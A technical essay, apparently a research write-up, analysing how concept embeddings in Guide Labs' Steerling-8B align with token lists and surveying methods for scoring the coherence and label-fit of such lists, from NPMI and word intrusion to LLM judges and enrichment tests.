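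The signal can also fail when concepts are active in the same passages, which passage labels make likely. K_c stops moving once the average row under the model's predictions matches the average row of the tokens that occur, with positions weighted by the concept's activation, regardless of which part of the model made the predictions right. If a "books" concept is active in the same passages and already raises "Penguin", the publishing vector gets little further push towards that token. Two concepts with identical activations would receive identical gradients, so the text couldn't determine how to divide the words between them. A library of more than 33,000 concepts must contain many close neighbours.

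Discovered concepts can take over a known concept's words in the same way. The independence loss is meant to limit this, but the measured dependence between the known and discovered parts rose sharply over the final third of Steerling-8B's pretraining. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavier masking combined with greater reliance on predicted activations.

### The residual removes most of the signal

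The published version of Steerling-8B has a residual, and this complicates the derivation. The residual is h − k̂ − û, so it contains K_c with a minus sign. Adding the three parts together gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

and K_c cancels. If the gradient flows through the residual as well as through k̂, K_c receives no signal from the language-modelling loss at all. The model would predict the same text for any value of K_c. K_c can learn about tokens only where something breaks the cancellation.

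Dropout is one thing that breaks it. During training, Guide Labs randomly removes part of the residual, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training. Where the residual is missing, the prediction has to come from the concepts, and K_c receives the full gradient. Standard dropout also scales up the entries it keeps, which gives K_c a small gradient in the opposite direction at those entries. On balance, standard dropout pulls k̂ + û towards h, most strongly where an error would change the predictions. The paper doesn't specify whether Guide Labs scales up the kept entries.

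Stopping the gradient at the residual would also work, because the residual would keep its value but be treated as a constant, and the formula above would hold in full. Guide Labs blocks gradients to the discovered part, but the paper doesn't specify whether it also blocks them through the residual.

The remaining possibility is a training technique in which the labels temporarily replace the detector's output. Guide Labs calls it teacher forcing. At each training step, with probability α, the module builds the known part from the chunk's labels instead of the predicted activations. If the residual still comes from the predictions, the sum becomes

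h̄ = h + k̂_GT − k̂

The label minus the prediction then replaces the activation k_c,t in the gradient. K_c moves towards tokens in labelled passages where the detector's prediction was too low, and away from tokens where it falsely detected the concept. If the module recomputes the residual from the labels, K_c cancels again. The paper's description fits either procedure, so it doesn't determine the exact signal that K_c received.

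The concept embeddings must have received some training signal, because their alignment rises during training, and a vector that stayed at its random starting point would have no reason to match its label. Evidence also suggests that the embeddings contribute much of the prediction. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, the effect on several benchmarks was small. Training without a residual from the start did much more harm. In a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The residual seems necessary for the model to learn well, even if the trained model can largely work without it.

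### Replacing predictions with labels

The best evidence on how alignment arises comes from an ablation in which Guide Labs changed only how far α fell during training. The lab trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 30 billion tokens. In each run, α started at 1, so the model at first always used the labels for the known part. α then fell to 0.5 and stayed there in one run, and fell to 0 in the other, where the model eventually used only its own detector.

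Known Concept Alignment kept rising in the model with α held at 0.5, reaching about 3.7 on its scale of 1 to 5, but stalled near 2.6 early in training in the model whose α fell to 0. The two models' capability measures (validation loss, HellaSwag accuracy and a score based on the MMLU knowledge test) overlapped throughout.

This is a large effect for a setting that did not visibly affect how well the model predicts text. Guide Labs also varied the block size, the masking schedule, the number of discovered concepts, the way it stored their embeddings, and how often it used the equivalent substitution for the discovered part. None of these changes noticeably affected alignment. The paper shows only one run for each setting, but a gap of about 1.1 points is unlikely to be noise when the other variations moved the score so little.

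The gradient may explain this alignment. Labels apply to whole passages, so a substituted activation must be the same at every position in the chunk. The weights in the sum are therefore 1 throughout the publishing passages and 0 elsewhere. If the residual does not remove this signal, K_c moves towards tokens that are more common in publishing passages than the rest of the model predicts. This is close to what Guide Labs calls lift, the frequency of a word in texts with a given concept divided by its overall frequency.

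When α is 0, the weights come from the detector, and the concept loss lets the detector activate almost anywhere in the passage. A detector that responds only to the word "publisher" would expose K_c to little else. The language-modelling loss can also make the activations carry information other than the label (concept leakage), which was one of Guide Labs' reasons for using substitution. Either account fits the result. Training with labels at random positions within the right passages would help distinguish them, because it would keep the label but remove the even coverage.

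Substitution seems to matter mainly while the vectors are forming. In the smaller models that Guide Labs trained for its scaling study, α fell from 0.5 to 0 during the last fifth of training, and alignment hardly changed. Steerling-8B's history is consistent with this, since its alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining, before α reached its minimum, and then settled at 3.73. Other schedules were changing at the same time, so the peak is weak evidence by itself.

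These results narrow the claim that alignment emerges without supervision. No pretraining loss specified which tokens relate to publishing, but in the ablation, training a detector on labels did not produce strong alignment by itself. The labels also had to enter the calculation that predicts the text, where they could determine which tokens acted on which embedding.

### Token lists in mid-training

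Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on another 150 billion, partly to make steering work. In a test on a late pretraining checkpoint, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, no matter how strongly the researchers injected their embeddings into earlier layers. The model's training had not included such injections.

Guide Labs therefore built a dataset of about 400 million tokens with a concept tag on each relevant token, so the labels no longer covered whole passages. In four phases of 90 steps each, it injected K_c at hidden positions tagged with concept c and added two losses.

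The "respond" loss is −log k_c,t, averaged over the injected positions, so it falls as the detector's activation for c approaches 1. Training on this loss connects the detector and the embedding, which pretraining had left as separate sets of weights. The loss has no term for which tokens should follow.

The "express" loss does. For each concept, Guide Labs compiled a set T_c of the vocabulary tokens with the highest lift in text tagged with that concept. The loss is

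L_express = −log Σ_{y in T_c} p_t,y

again averaged over the injected positions. It falls as the model gives more total probability to the tokens in the set. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p_t − r_t, where r_t keeps only the probabilities of tokens in T_c and rescales them to add up to 1. This has the same form as the language-modelling gradient, with the single correct token replaced by a whole set of related ones.

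The loss is direct supervision, because where its gradient reaches K_c, it moves K_c towards the rows of listed tokens, whether or not those tokens occur at that point in the text. The paper doesn't mention freezing K_c during these phases. Even if K_c was frozen, the loss could still move the listed tokens' rows closer to it. Guide Labs says it added the loss because a concept's direction "may still place weight on unrelated tokens such as fillers", which would make the concept's top-token list imperfect.

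Guide Labs' statement that no training objective directly supervises alignment applies to the pretrained checkpoint of Steerling-8B, which had an alignment score of 3.730. Strictly, it doesn't apply to the model after mid-training, which had the score of 3.770 that the company reports in its scaling analysis. Almost all of the alignment was therefore present before the model saw any token lists.

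Mid-training added the express loss, but it also changed the data, reduced α to 0, lowered the learning rate to zero and limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts. Some of these changes may have reduced alignment while the express loss increased it, so the difference of 0.04 doesn't isolate the effect of the express loss. The score is also an average over a random sample of concepts, so a difference this small could come from sampling. The relevant figure for whether alignment can arise indirectly is 3.730.

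### Meaning from prediction alone

Labels and passages can align K_c with the right tokens if the rows for related tokens already lie close together. In the toy example, "paperback" rose only because its row resembled the row for "Penguin". There is a theoretical reason to expect this arrangement even in a model with no concept labels.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table with a row for every token and a column for every context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's mean and apply the singular value decomposition, which breaks the resulting table into a sum of simple patterns. Pattern k consists of a vector u_k of token weights, a vector v_k of context weights, and a strength σ_k. They call each pattern a concept.

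The model never builds this table. But under the assumptions discussed below, training brings the token rows W and the matrix of context vectors H close to a factorisation of it:

W ∝ U Σ^½ R and H ∝ Rᵀ Σ^½ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are the token and context weights, Σ contains the strengths, and R is an arbitrary rotation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis represent a concept among the contexts as H v_k, the sum of the context vectors weighted by v_k. Multiplying this vector by W gives, up to scale,

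W H v_k = σ_k u_k

So in this idealised model, a concept vector's top tokens are exactly those with the largest weights in the pattern, and this alignment results from how prediction arranges both sets of vectors.

In an example with four tokens and four contexts, "Penguin" and "Wiley" can each follow "a paperback from" and "a book published by", while "breakpoint" and "exception" can each follow "the debugger stopped at the" and "the program hit an unexpected". The table has a row for each token and a column for each context, with a one where the token can follow the context and a zero where it can't. Every column has two ones, so its mean is 0.5, and centring turns the entries into 0.5 and −0.5. The centred table is a single pattern of strength 2, in which the publishers' names have weights of 0.5 and the programming words have weights of −0.5. In the list for this concept, "Penguin" and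 "Wiley" score 1 each and the other two score −1. "Penguin" and "Wiley" are grouped because they can follow the same contexts, even though they never appear in the same sentence.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis demonstrate the idea on a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", completed with plants and animals. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals. The next one separates mammals from other animals, but among plant properties it contrasts growing roots with reproducing by pollen. They conclude that individual patterns often have no clear human meaning and that familiar categories correspond to combinations of signs across several patterns. For example, "mammal" combines two patterns and "feline" combines three.

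Prediction may arrange the embedding space by meaning and still give no reason for any single vector learned without labels to match a named category. A labelled concept has an advantage because its label can select the combination of patterns that corresponds to a category such as publishing.

The theory rests on strong assumptions. It lets training choose the vector for every context freely, whereas a real network has to compute it from the words. It requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, but Steerling-8B has 4,096 entries for 100,281 tokens. It describes the limit of very long training with a vanishing penalty on the size of the vectors, where only whether a token can follow a context matters, not how often it does. Even under these assumptions, the centred table is a proven substitute for the model's logits only in symmetric cases, though experiments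 support it in others. A related result, that training learns the strongest patterns first, uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

The penalty in the theory also restricts the geometry more than real training does. Park and colleagues showed that stretching the token rows and shrinking the hidden states to match leaves the predictions unchanged. The theory penalises the size of both equally, so this rescaling would increase the penalty, and only rotations remain free. Steerling-8B's training excludes its embeddings from weight decay, the usual form of this penalty, so its geometry needn't be restricted in the same way.

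The theory's groups also don't look quite like the lists for known concepts. The theory groups tokens that can follow the same contexts, such as the names of two publishers. "ISBN", "Press" and "978" belong to the same subject as "Penguin", but they rarely follow the same contexts. A passage label covers all of them because it applies to every position in the text. The mixed list for Steerling-8B's publishing concept is therefore more likely to reflect the labels than the geometry of prediction alone. A list of only publishers' names, or only plural nouns, would be closer to what the theory predicts.

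### Degrees of supervision

Discovered concepts in Steerling-8B are a better test of what can happen without labels. The pretraining configuration blocks the gradient from the language-modelling loss to the discovered part. If that applies to the embeddings as well as the activations, the vectors U_j are trained only to reconstruct what the known concepts leave over and to stay uncorrelated with them. Neither objective involves W, so any match between U_j and a group of related tokens must then come through h, which the transformer is trained to produce in a form that W can decode into tokens.

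A sparse autoencoder feature is in a similar position, except that the hidden states it rebuilds belong to a model that has finished training. The four cases differ in how much the training specifies about tokens:

| Vector | What its training specifies | How tokens influence it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | The hidden states of a finished model | Only through those hidden states |
| Discovered concept | The part of h that the labelled concepts leave over | Only through h, while the model is still learning |
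| Known concept in pretraining | The passages that contain the concept, and the text itself | Through text prediction, wherever the concept is active or labelled |
| Known concept after the steering phases | A list of tokens for the concept as well | Through a loss that raises the listed tokens |

A coherent list means something different in each row. For a known concept after the steering phases, it may partly show that the express loss worked. For the same concept in pretraining, it shows that passage labels and text prediction were enough to produce the alignment. For a discovered concept or an SAE feature, it suggests that the model's own hidden states contain a direction for that group of words. Guide Labs has published 50 examples of discovered concepts, which can show that some of the 101,196 vectors have coherent lists. The examples can't independently test whether a vector matches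 its name, because the names came from the same top tokens.

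## Scoring whether a token list shares one meaning

Researchers first had to score unlabelled word lists when they worked with topic models. A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of unlabelled documents and represents each theme as a probability for every word in the vocabulary. People interpret a topic by reading its ten or so most probable words, much as they interpret a concept embedding by reading its top tokens. Researchers have argued since at least 2009 about how to tell a good list from a bad one, and most label-free measures of coherence come from that work.

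### Similarity in an independent embedding space

The simplest measure looks up each token in a separately trained embedding model and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

S = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

Here e_i is the separate model's vector for token i, and k is the length of the list. If the cosines are 0.5 for "Penguin" and "Wiley", 0.4 for "Penguin" and "ISBN", and 0.6 for "Wiley" and "ISBN", the list scores 0.5. Adding a stray "engage" with a cosine of 0.1 to each of the others lowers the score to 0.3, because the stray token is in three of the six pairs. In a list of ten it would be in only nine of 45 pairs, so scores for lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

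Scoring the list with the model's own token rows would avoid the need for another model, but it is partly circular. The tokens are on the list because their rows point towards the concept embedding K, and rows that point towards the same vector tend to point towards each other. If two rows each have a cosine of 0.9 with K, their cosine with each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. At 0.3 there is no such guarantee, but two rows with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of about 0.09, several times what is typical for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Clusters among the token rows make this worse, because even a meaningless vector gets a good score if it points towards a cluster.

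A separate model removes the selection effect, though it probably learned from similar text and may share some of the same biases. It can also struggle with tokens such as "978" or "_eq", which aren't words. Many embedding models give even unrelated words a clearly positive cosine, so a score of 0.3 means little without scores for random lists to compare it with. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, recommend developing coherence measures of this kind, because large pretrained embeddings contain knowledge that a small specialised corpus lacks. They used such embeddings to build some of their topic models, to pick similar topics for one human test and to check the difficulty of another, but not to score coherence, so their results don't show how well the measure would work.

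### Co-occurrence in text

Another approach is to count how often the tokens appear near each other in a large reference corpus. According to *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), early work got its best results by adding up the pointwise mutual information of word pairs in a window sliding over Wikipedia, and later work normalised it. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) for two words a and b is

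NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a) is the share of windows that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the words only ever appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. The list's score is the average over all pairs, as in *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026).

Suppose that out of a million windows of ten words, 1,000 contain "Penguin", 2,000 contain "paperback" and 100 contain both. The two words would be expected to share two windows by chance, so they co-occur 50 times as often as expected. Their NPMI is ln 50 / −ln 0.0001 = 3.91 / 9.21, or about 0.42. If "the" appears in 600,000 windows, including 600 of the 1,000 with "Penguin", that pair scores 0. NPMI therefore penalises the common words that often top lists ranked by dot product.

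NPMI has a more serious weakness with rare tokens. If two tokens each occur in only two windows, both times together, they get the maximum score of 1, even though both windows could come from copies of the same web page. NPMI also gives low scores to words that can replace each other. A sentence about a book usually names one publisher, so "Penguin" and "Wiley" may rarely appear in the same ten-word window. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, learning to predict the next token groups tokens that can follow the same contexts, and NPMI would often score these tokens too low.

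Token lists pose a further difficulty because the reference corpus has to be split by the model's own tokeniser, which makes fragments such as "prin" and "cess" co-occur every time "princess" appears.

### Word intrusion

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) used human judgments instead of statistics. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people immediately find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five words have no common theme, people have to guess, and they are right one time in six.

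The score for a topic, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (number of people who pick the intruder) / (number of people asked)

The study covered three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each puzzle. The researchers removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge, and they told the workers to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. A test of publishing tokens could hardly remove proper nouns, since publishers' names such as "Penguin" and "Wiley" are central to the list.

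The researchers were surprised to find that the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, was generally the best at predicting held-out text but produced the topics people found hardest to make sense of. Across the models, better prediction went with lower precision. Similarly, in Guide Labs' ablation, two models that predicted text about equally well ended more than a point apart on alignment. In both cases, no one could have used the prediction loss to tell which model had the better lists.

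The intrusion test heavily penalizes a list with one odd word. One New York Times topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words. At most one worker can have found the planted intruder, so the topic scored no better than random guessing even though four of its five words belong together. An average over word pairs would have penalized it less. The two kinds of measure also differ more generally. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.109 between precision and average word-pair similarity, measured with a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Precision was also lower for words with many senses, so lists containing "Penguin" and "Press" may score lower.

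To use the puzzle on a concept embedding, we can merge spelling variants among its top tokens, take five, and add an intruder from the top of another concept's list. The number of judges matters because a small group can score well by guessing. If eight judges guess blindly, four or more will pick the intruder about 3% of the time. If the lists for all 33,744 of Steerling-8B's known concepts were meaningless, roughly 1,000 would still reach a precision of at least 0.5.

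The choice of intruder also affects how hard a puzzle is. Prouteau and colleagues ran 330 puzzles on topics from philosophy of science journals, each with four topic words and one intruder, then measured how similar each intruder was to the topic words. More similar intruders were harder to find, although the correlation was weak (−0.145) and correcting for it did not change which models came first and last. With tens of thousands of concepts, many of them close in meaning, an intruder from a random list would usually be easy to spot, while one from a neighbouring list might be unfairly hard.

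They also introduced a puzzle that suits vectors with more than one meaning. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. A "sports" vector that also encodes gender might list five sports and five pronouns, and neither a pairwise average nor an intrusion test would clearly show that the list has two clean themes. But the new puzzle is harder to judge. Agreement between annotators was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for intrusion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

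### When automatic scores and people disagree

After 2009 most researchers stopped using human evaluation. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers that claimed neural topic models had better coherence than earlier models. None included a systematic human evaluation, and about three quarters did not name the reference corpus used for their automatic scores, so nobody could reproduce those scores exactly.

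The team then ran the missing experiment. They trained one classical model and two neural ones on Wikipedia and New York Times text, took 50 topics from each, and had at least 15 people judge every topic. One group did the intrusion puzzle, and another rated how related the top ten words were on a scale from 1 to 3. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. It also did better on the intrusion puzzle, but people rated the classical model's topics as more related.

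Topic by topic, NPMI's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the corpora. To test how this affects comparisons between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores. The best alternative measure was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Papers have still continued to justify using NPMI by its agreement with people. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025), for example, describes it as the coherence measure that correlates best with human judgement.

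Individual lists show where the disagreement comes from:

| Some words from the list | NPMI | Mean rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6mo, otc, qtr, nyse | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| militia, frigate, muskets, skirmish | 0.11 | 3.00 | 69% |
| medicaid, hospitals, welfare, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

The stock-market abbreviations constantly appear together in financial tables, so they get high NPMI scores, but most people don't know what they mean. Over 90% of responses to topics from the classical model reported familiarity with the words, compared with 70% for D-VAE. People still found the intruder among the abbreviations fairly often, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among them. The "bedroom" list reflects a real pattern in the newspaper's property advertisements, but without that context its words don't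 obviously belong together. The military and medical words are clearly related but seldom occur within ten words of each other.

The score isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people. A concept vector for property advertisements, for example, would be a good concept. But the disagreement does mean that a high NPMI can't replace a judgement that the tokens share a meaning, especially for the narrow vocabularies that a library of 100,000 discovered concepts is likely to contain.

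Prouteau and colleagues found an even sharper reversal in 2026. They measured coherence automatically with C_v, which compares the words' patterns of NPMI scores. Of their six topic models, Top2Vec had the highest coherence but the lowest intrusion accuracy, at 69%, while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. Top2Vec is the closest of the six to a concept embedding because it picks its words by cosine similarity to a central vector. This is a reason to test token lists on people, but the confidence intervals were wide and all the text came from one academic field, so we can't predict from it that the lists will fail.

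More fundamentally, coherence may be the wrong thing to measure. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses two topics from a survey on immigration that share five of their top ten words. The survey's researchers labelled one "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". Spotting an intruder in either list would be easy, but it would not help a reader tell the two topics apart. Hingmire and colleagues also asked 36 people to label topics and explain their reasoning, and concluded that people settle on a few striking words and then adjust the meaning to fit the rest. For example, a reader who sees "ISBN" may decide that the list is about publishing and then stretch that meaning to fit "engage".

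### Language models as judges

Large language models made it practical to ask for judgements again. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the same 300 topics that Hoyle and colleagues had given to people. Its ratings from 1 to 3 correlated at 0.59 with the human average, compared with 0.44 for NPMI at its best setting. Agreement among the human raters was 0.65, which left little room for improvement.

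ChatGPT also performed much like people on the intrusion puzzle, finding 72.2% of the intruders compared with their 71.2%. But it succeeded and failed on different topics, and its correlation with people was only 0.36, slightly below NPMI's 0.40. Because a judge can match the human average over many lists and still judge individual lists poorly, a report on concept embeddings should compare its LLM judge with people on individual lists. Newer models may well agree with people more closely.

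*Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports an LLM rating from 1 to 3 and an LLM intrusion test alongside NPMI. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and describes every point, which makes a score easier to interpret. A 5 means that all the words belong to a single concept, a 4 allows one marginal word, and a 2 means a loose theme with several words off topic. Guide Labs' Known Concept Alignment also uses an LLM rating, but its judge sees the label. The company has a separate composite coherence score for discovered concepts.

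*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) does without a planted intruder. A chatbot names the theme of a list and then flags every word that doesn't fit. The score for a list of m words with I flagged is

1 − I / m

so a ten-token publishing list with only "engage" flagged would get 0.9. This makes use of every token, and it shows which ones are the trouble. But the chatbot has to commit to a theme first, and if it picks the wrong one it will flag the wrong tokens.

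Recent evidence suggests that how well an LLM judge agrees with people depends on where the lists came from. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, had GPT-5.5 judge how similar a topic's meaning remained over the years, and compared its scores with those of three annotators. The correlations on three datasets were 0.61, 0.72 and 0.50 for one topic model, and 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19 for the other. Each correlation rests on only 20 topics, and judging similarity over time is a different task from judging the coherence of one list. But the judge, prompt and datasets were the same for both models, so validation on one source of lists can't be assumed to carry over to another. An LLM judge validated on topic models needs to be validated again on concept embeddings, whose lists contain word fragments, code and stray punctuation.

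Even accurate ratings of word lists may not show whether the underlying concept is a good one. Stammbach and colleagues also tried to use ChatGPT's ratings of word lists to choose how many topics a model should have, but the ratings didn't track how well the topics matched human categories of the documents. They got much better results by having ChatGPT label the documents and then checking whether documents in the same topic received the same label. For a concept embedding, the equivalent would be to look at the passages where the concept is active.

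### The shape of the whole ranking

Every measure so far sees about ten tokens out of Steerling-8B's 100,281. The remaining scores contain information too, and the cheapest way to use it is to describe the shape of their distribution. We first standardise each score by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives z_y for token y. Then

skewness = average of z_y³

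kurtosis = average of z_y⁴

A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Positive skewness means a longer tail on the high side, and high kurtosis means more extreme scores on either side than a bell curve has.

Suppose 99,990 token scores follow a bell curve and ten more lie 12 standard deviations above the mean. Those ten tokens raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 4.9 and the skewness from 0 to about 0.17. Without them, the highest of 100,000 scores would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A top-ten list looks equally credible in both cases, but the vector singles out a group of tokens only in the first.

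SAE features from GPT-2 small differ in how their effects are distributed across the vocabulary. Most have a rough bell curve with some outliers, which often form a recognisable group. Features with very high kurtosis and a small spread tend to raise a few particular tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks. A long upper tail often belongs to a larger set, such as digits or one form of the verb. Some features have two humps, raising about half the vocabulary and lowering the other half depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. The top ten tokens for such a feature could suggest almost any theme, even though its main effect is on tens of thousands of tokens.

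However, kurtosis doesn't show whether the top tokens share a meaning. Ten unrelated tokens produce the same kurtosis as ten publishers if their scores are the same. Kurtosis can also exceed 3 for a random vector, because the rows of W differ in length and longer rows get more extreme scores. If half the rows were twice as long as the other half, the expected kurtosis for random directions would be about 3 × 8.5 / 2.5² = 4.1. High kurtosis is therefore best used to find vectors worth a closer look.

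### Enrichment in predefined word lists

Interpretability researchers have adapted a standard test that biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in, for example, a tumour. They fix a set of tokens in advance, such as all past-tense verbs, and test whether the set ranks unusually high for a given vector.

The test goes down the full ranking from the top and keeps a running sum, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In its simplest form, for a vocabulary of N tokens and a set of n, the sum after position i is

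R(i) = (set tokens so far) / n − (other tokens so far) / (N − n)

and the enrichment score is the value of R(i) furthest from zero. If three publishing words were at ranks 1, 2 and 4 in a vocabulary of ten, the sum would peak at rank 4 with 3/3 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A set scattered at random stays closer to zero.

This can reveal effects that are spread too thinly to show up in a top-ten list. Suppose a vector raises the scores of 500 past-tense verbs by 0.3 standard deviations each. Typically none of them would make the top ten, but their average would be almost seven standard errors above the rest if their scores were otherwise independent. The scores won't be independent, because related tokens have similar rows and even a random vector tends to move them together. The result should therefore be compared with results from random vectors rather than shuffled tokens.

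The top ten tokens for feature 89 of the GPT-2 small autoencoder suggest that it promotes two-letter capitals after a space, but that concept is too narrow. The enrichment test picked the feature out for a set of 2,775 tokens in capital letters, and a plot of the scores, along with the texts where the feature is active, shows that it raises the scores of many different ones.

The test can also make a feature look narrower than it is. Feature 2896 scored well for a list of the 300 most common American boys' names but not for girls' names. Its highest tokens also included titles such as "Mr", its lowest were strongly associated with women, and it often becomes active on punctuation after "he" or "his". It seems to concern gender more broadly, and boys' names were the closest set tested. Overlapping sets cause similar confusion, since most English past participles look exactly like past tenses.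 Errors in the sets also cause confusion. An automatic tagger wrongly included "Viking" and "String" among the "-ing" verbs, and a feature that promotes such verbs did not promote them.

Enrichment needs no label for the vector, but someone has to choose the right token set beforehand, so it suits grammar, spelling and names better than unforeseen concepts. Testing 100 sets against 100,000 vectors also requires ten million tests, so many high scores will occur by chance unless the threshold accounts for the number of tests. The GPT-2 small scores were reported without significance levels.

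### Coherent for trivial reasons

A list can pass most of these tests even if the vector doesn't stand for an idea. The entries below follow from how each measure works, not from experiments.

| List | What the tokens share | Measures likely to overrate it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| publish, publishes, published, publishing | One stem | Embedding similarity, intrusion, LLM ratings | Keep one form per stem |
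| Ring, String, Viking, King | An ending | Intrusion, if judges notice spelling | Choose an intruder with the same ending |
| prin, cess | One word that the tokeniser split | Co-occurrence | Ignore pairs from within one word |
| Tokens that the training text almost never contains | Rarity | Similarity in the model's own rows | Set a minimum frequency |

Inflections are the most common problem. Five forms of "publish" are five tokens but one word, so any other word looks like an intruder next to them. The vector may still represent publishing, but the list is much weaker evidence of that than "Penguin", "ISBN" and "paperback" would be, because similar spelling alone could have grouped the forms. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) has a language model score repetitiveness separately from coherence, which at least makes the problem visible.

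Rare tokens cluster because of how training updates their rows, regardless of what they mean. Wherever a token is the wrong answer, the cross-entropy gradient pushes its row away from the hidden state, in proportion to the token's predicted probability. A token that never occurs gets no pull in the other direction, so all such tokens move away from the average hidden state and end up with similar rows. A concept embedding that points the same way will have a list full of these tokens, and the list will score high on similarity in the model's own space. NPMI is no more reliable here, since it is undefined for tokens missing from the reference corpus and can be close to 1 for a pair seen together on a single page. Prouteau and colleagues matched the frequency of each intruder to that of the topic's words. The same precaution would stop judges from identifying the intruder just because it is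 the only familiar token in a list of rare ones.

Lists whose tokens share only a form can still be accurate, so a test shouldn't reject them all. Guide Labs' discovered concepts include British spelling and broken Unicode, which are defined by form. "Colour", "centre" and "organise" have no subject in common, so a judge told to ignore spelling, as Chang's workers were, would give an accurate list a low score. Scoring form and meaning separately avoids this, because a British spelling list can then score high on form and low on meaning.

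## Scoring the match between tokens and a known label

A concept's token list can be coherent and still not match the concept's label. Guide Labs tests for this mismatch with Known Concept Alignment, on which Steerling-8B scores 3.77 out of 5. The score's value as evidence depends on the source of the labels and the instructions given to the judge.

### From a concept embedding to a rating

Madsen and colleagues draw a random sample of known concepts and compute the top-token list of each. They then give a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, the concept's label, its one-sentence description and the tokens. The judge replies with a whole number from 1 to 5 and no explanation. The model's score is the average over the sample:

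alignment = (1 / n) · Σ_c r(label_c, description_c, T_k(c))

Here n is the number of concepts in the sample, T_k(c) is the list of the top k tokens for concept c, and r is the judge's rating. The judge runs at temperature 0, so it always gives its most probable answer. This makes the ratings repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

The prompt defines the five ratings roughly as follows:

| Rating | Condition |
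|---|---|
| 5 | Most tokens relate directly to the concept |
| 4 | The tokens mostly fit, with minor noise |
| 3 | Some tokens fit, but many are off topic |
| 2 | Only a few tokens connect to the concept |
| 1 | The tokens don't represent the concept at all |

A token doesn't have to appear in the label to count. The prompt accepts proper nouns, abbreviations, parts of words and related terms. This is sensible, because "Penguin" and "978" would fail a literal comparison with "academic and commercial publishing". Guide Labs' plotted list for that concept has five good tokens and one stray, "engage", so it would probably get a 4.

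The rubric measures how much of the list fits the label, so a list that covers only a small part of the concept can still score well. A vector that captured only ISBNs, with "ISBN", "978" and their spelling variants at the top, could get a 5 under the publishing label. The rubric also doesn't test whether the list fits this label better than similar ones. "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Press" would fit "university presses", "book distribution" and "library cataloguing" equally well. The paper's definition of the metric reserves a 5 for tokens that "unambiguously represent the named concept", but the prompt requires only that most of them relate to it directly.

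Neither the definition of the metric nor the description of the judge specifies k or n, and both values affect the score. Suppose a vector has six good tokens followed by unrelated ones. The list deserves a 5 if k = 6, but if k = 20 it includes 14 unrelated tokens and probably deserves a 2 under the rubric. Scores from two models are therefore comparable only if the lists have the same length.

The sample size determines which differences are worth discussing. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is 0.1 for 100 concepts and about 0.03 for 1,000. Steerling-8B's score rose from 3.73 to 3.77 during mid-training. If Guide Labs drew a fresh sample each time, it would need about 5,000 concepts per sample for that 0.04 difference to reach two standard errors. It would need fewer if it rated the same concepts both times.

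### An LLM wrote the labels

A language model wrote the labels, although the paper and the judge's prompt both call them "human-assigned". Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes concept embeddings moving closer to the meaning that a human assigned.

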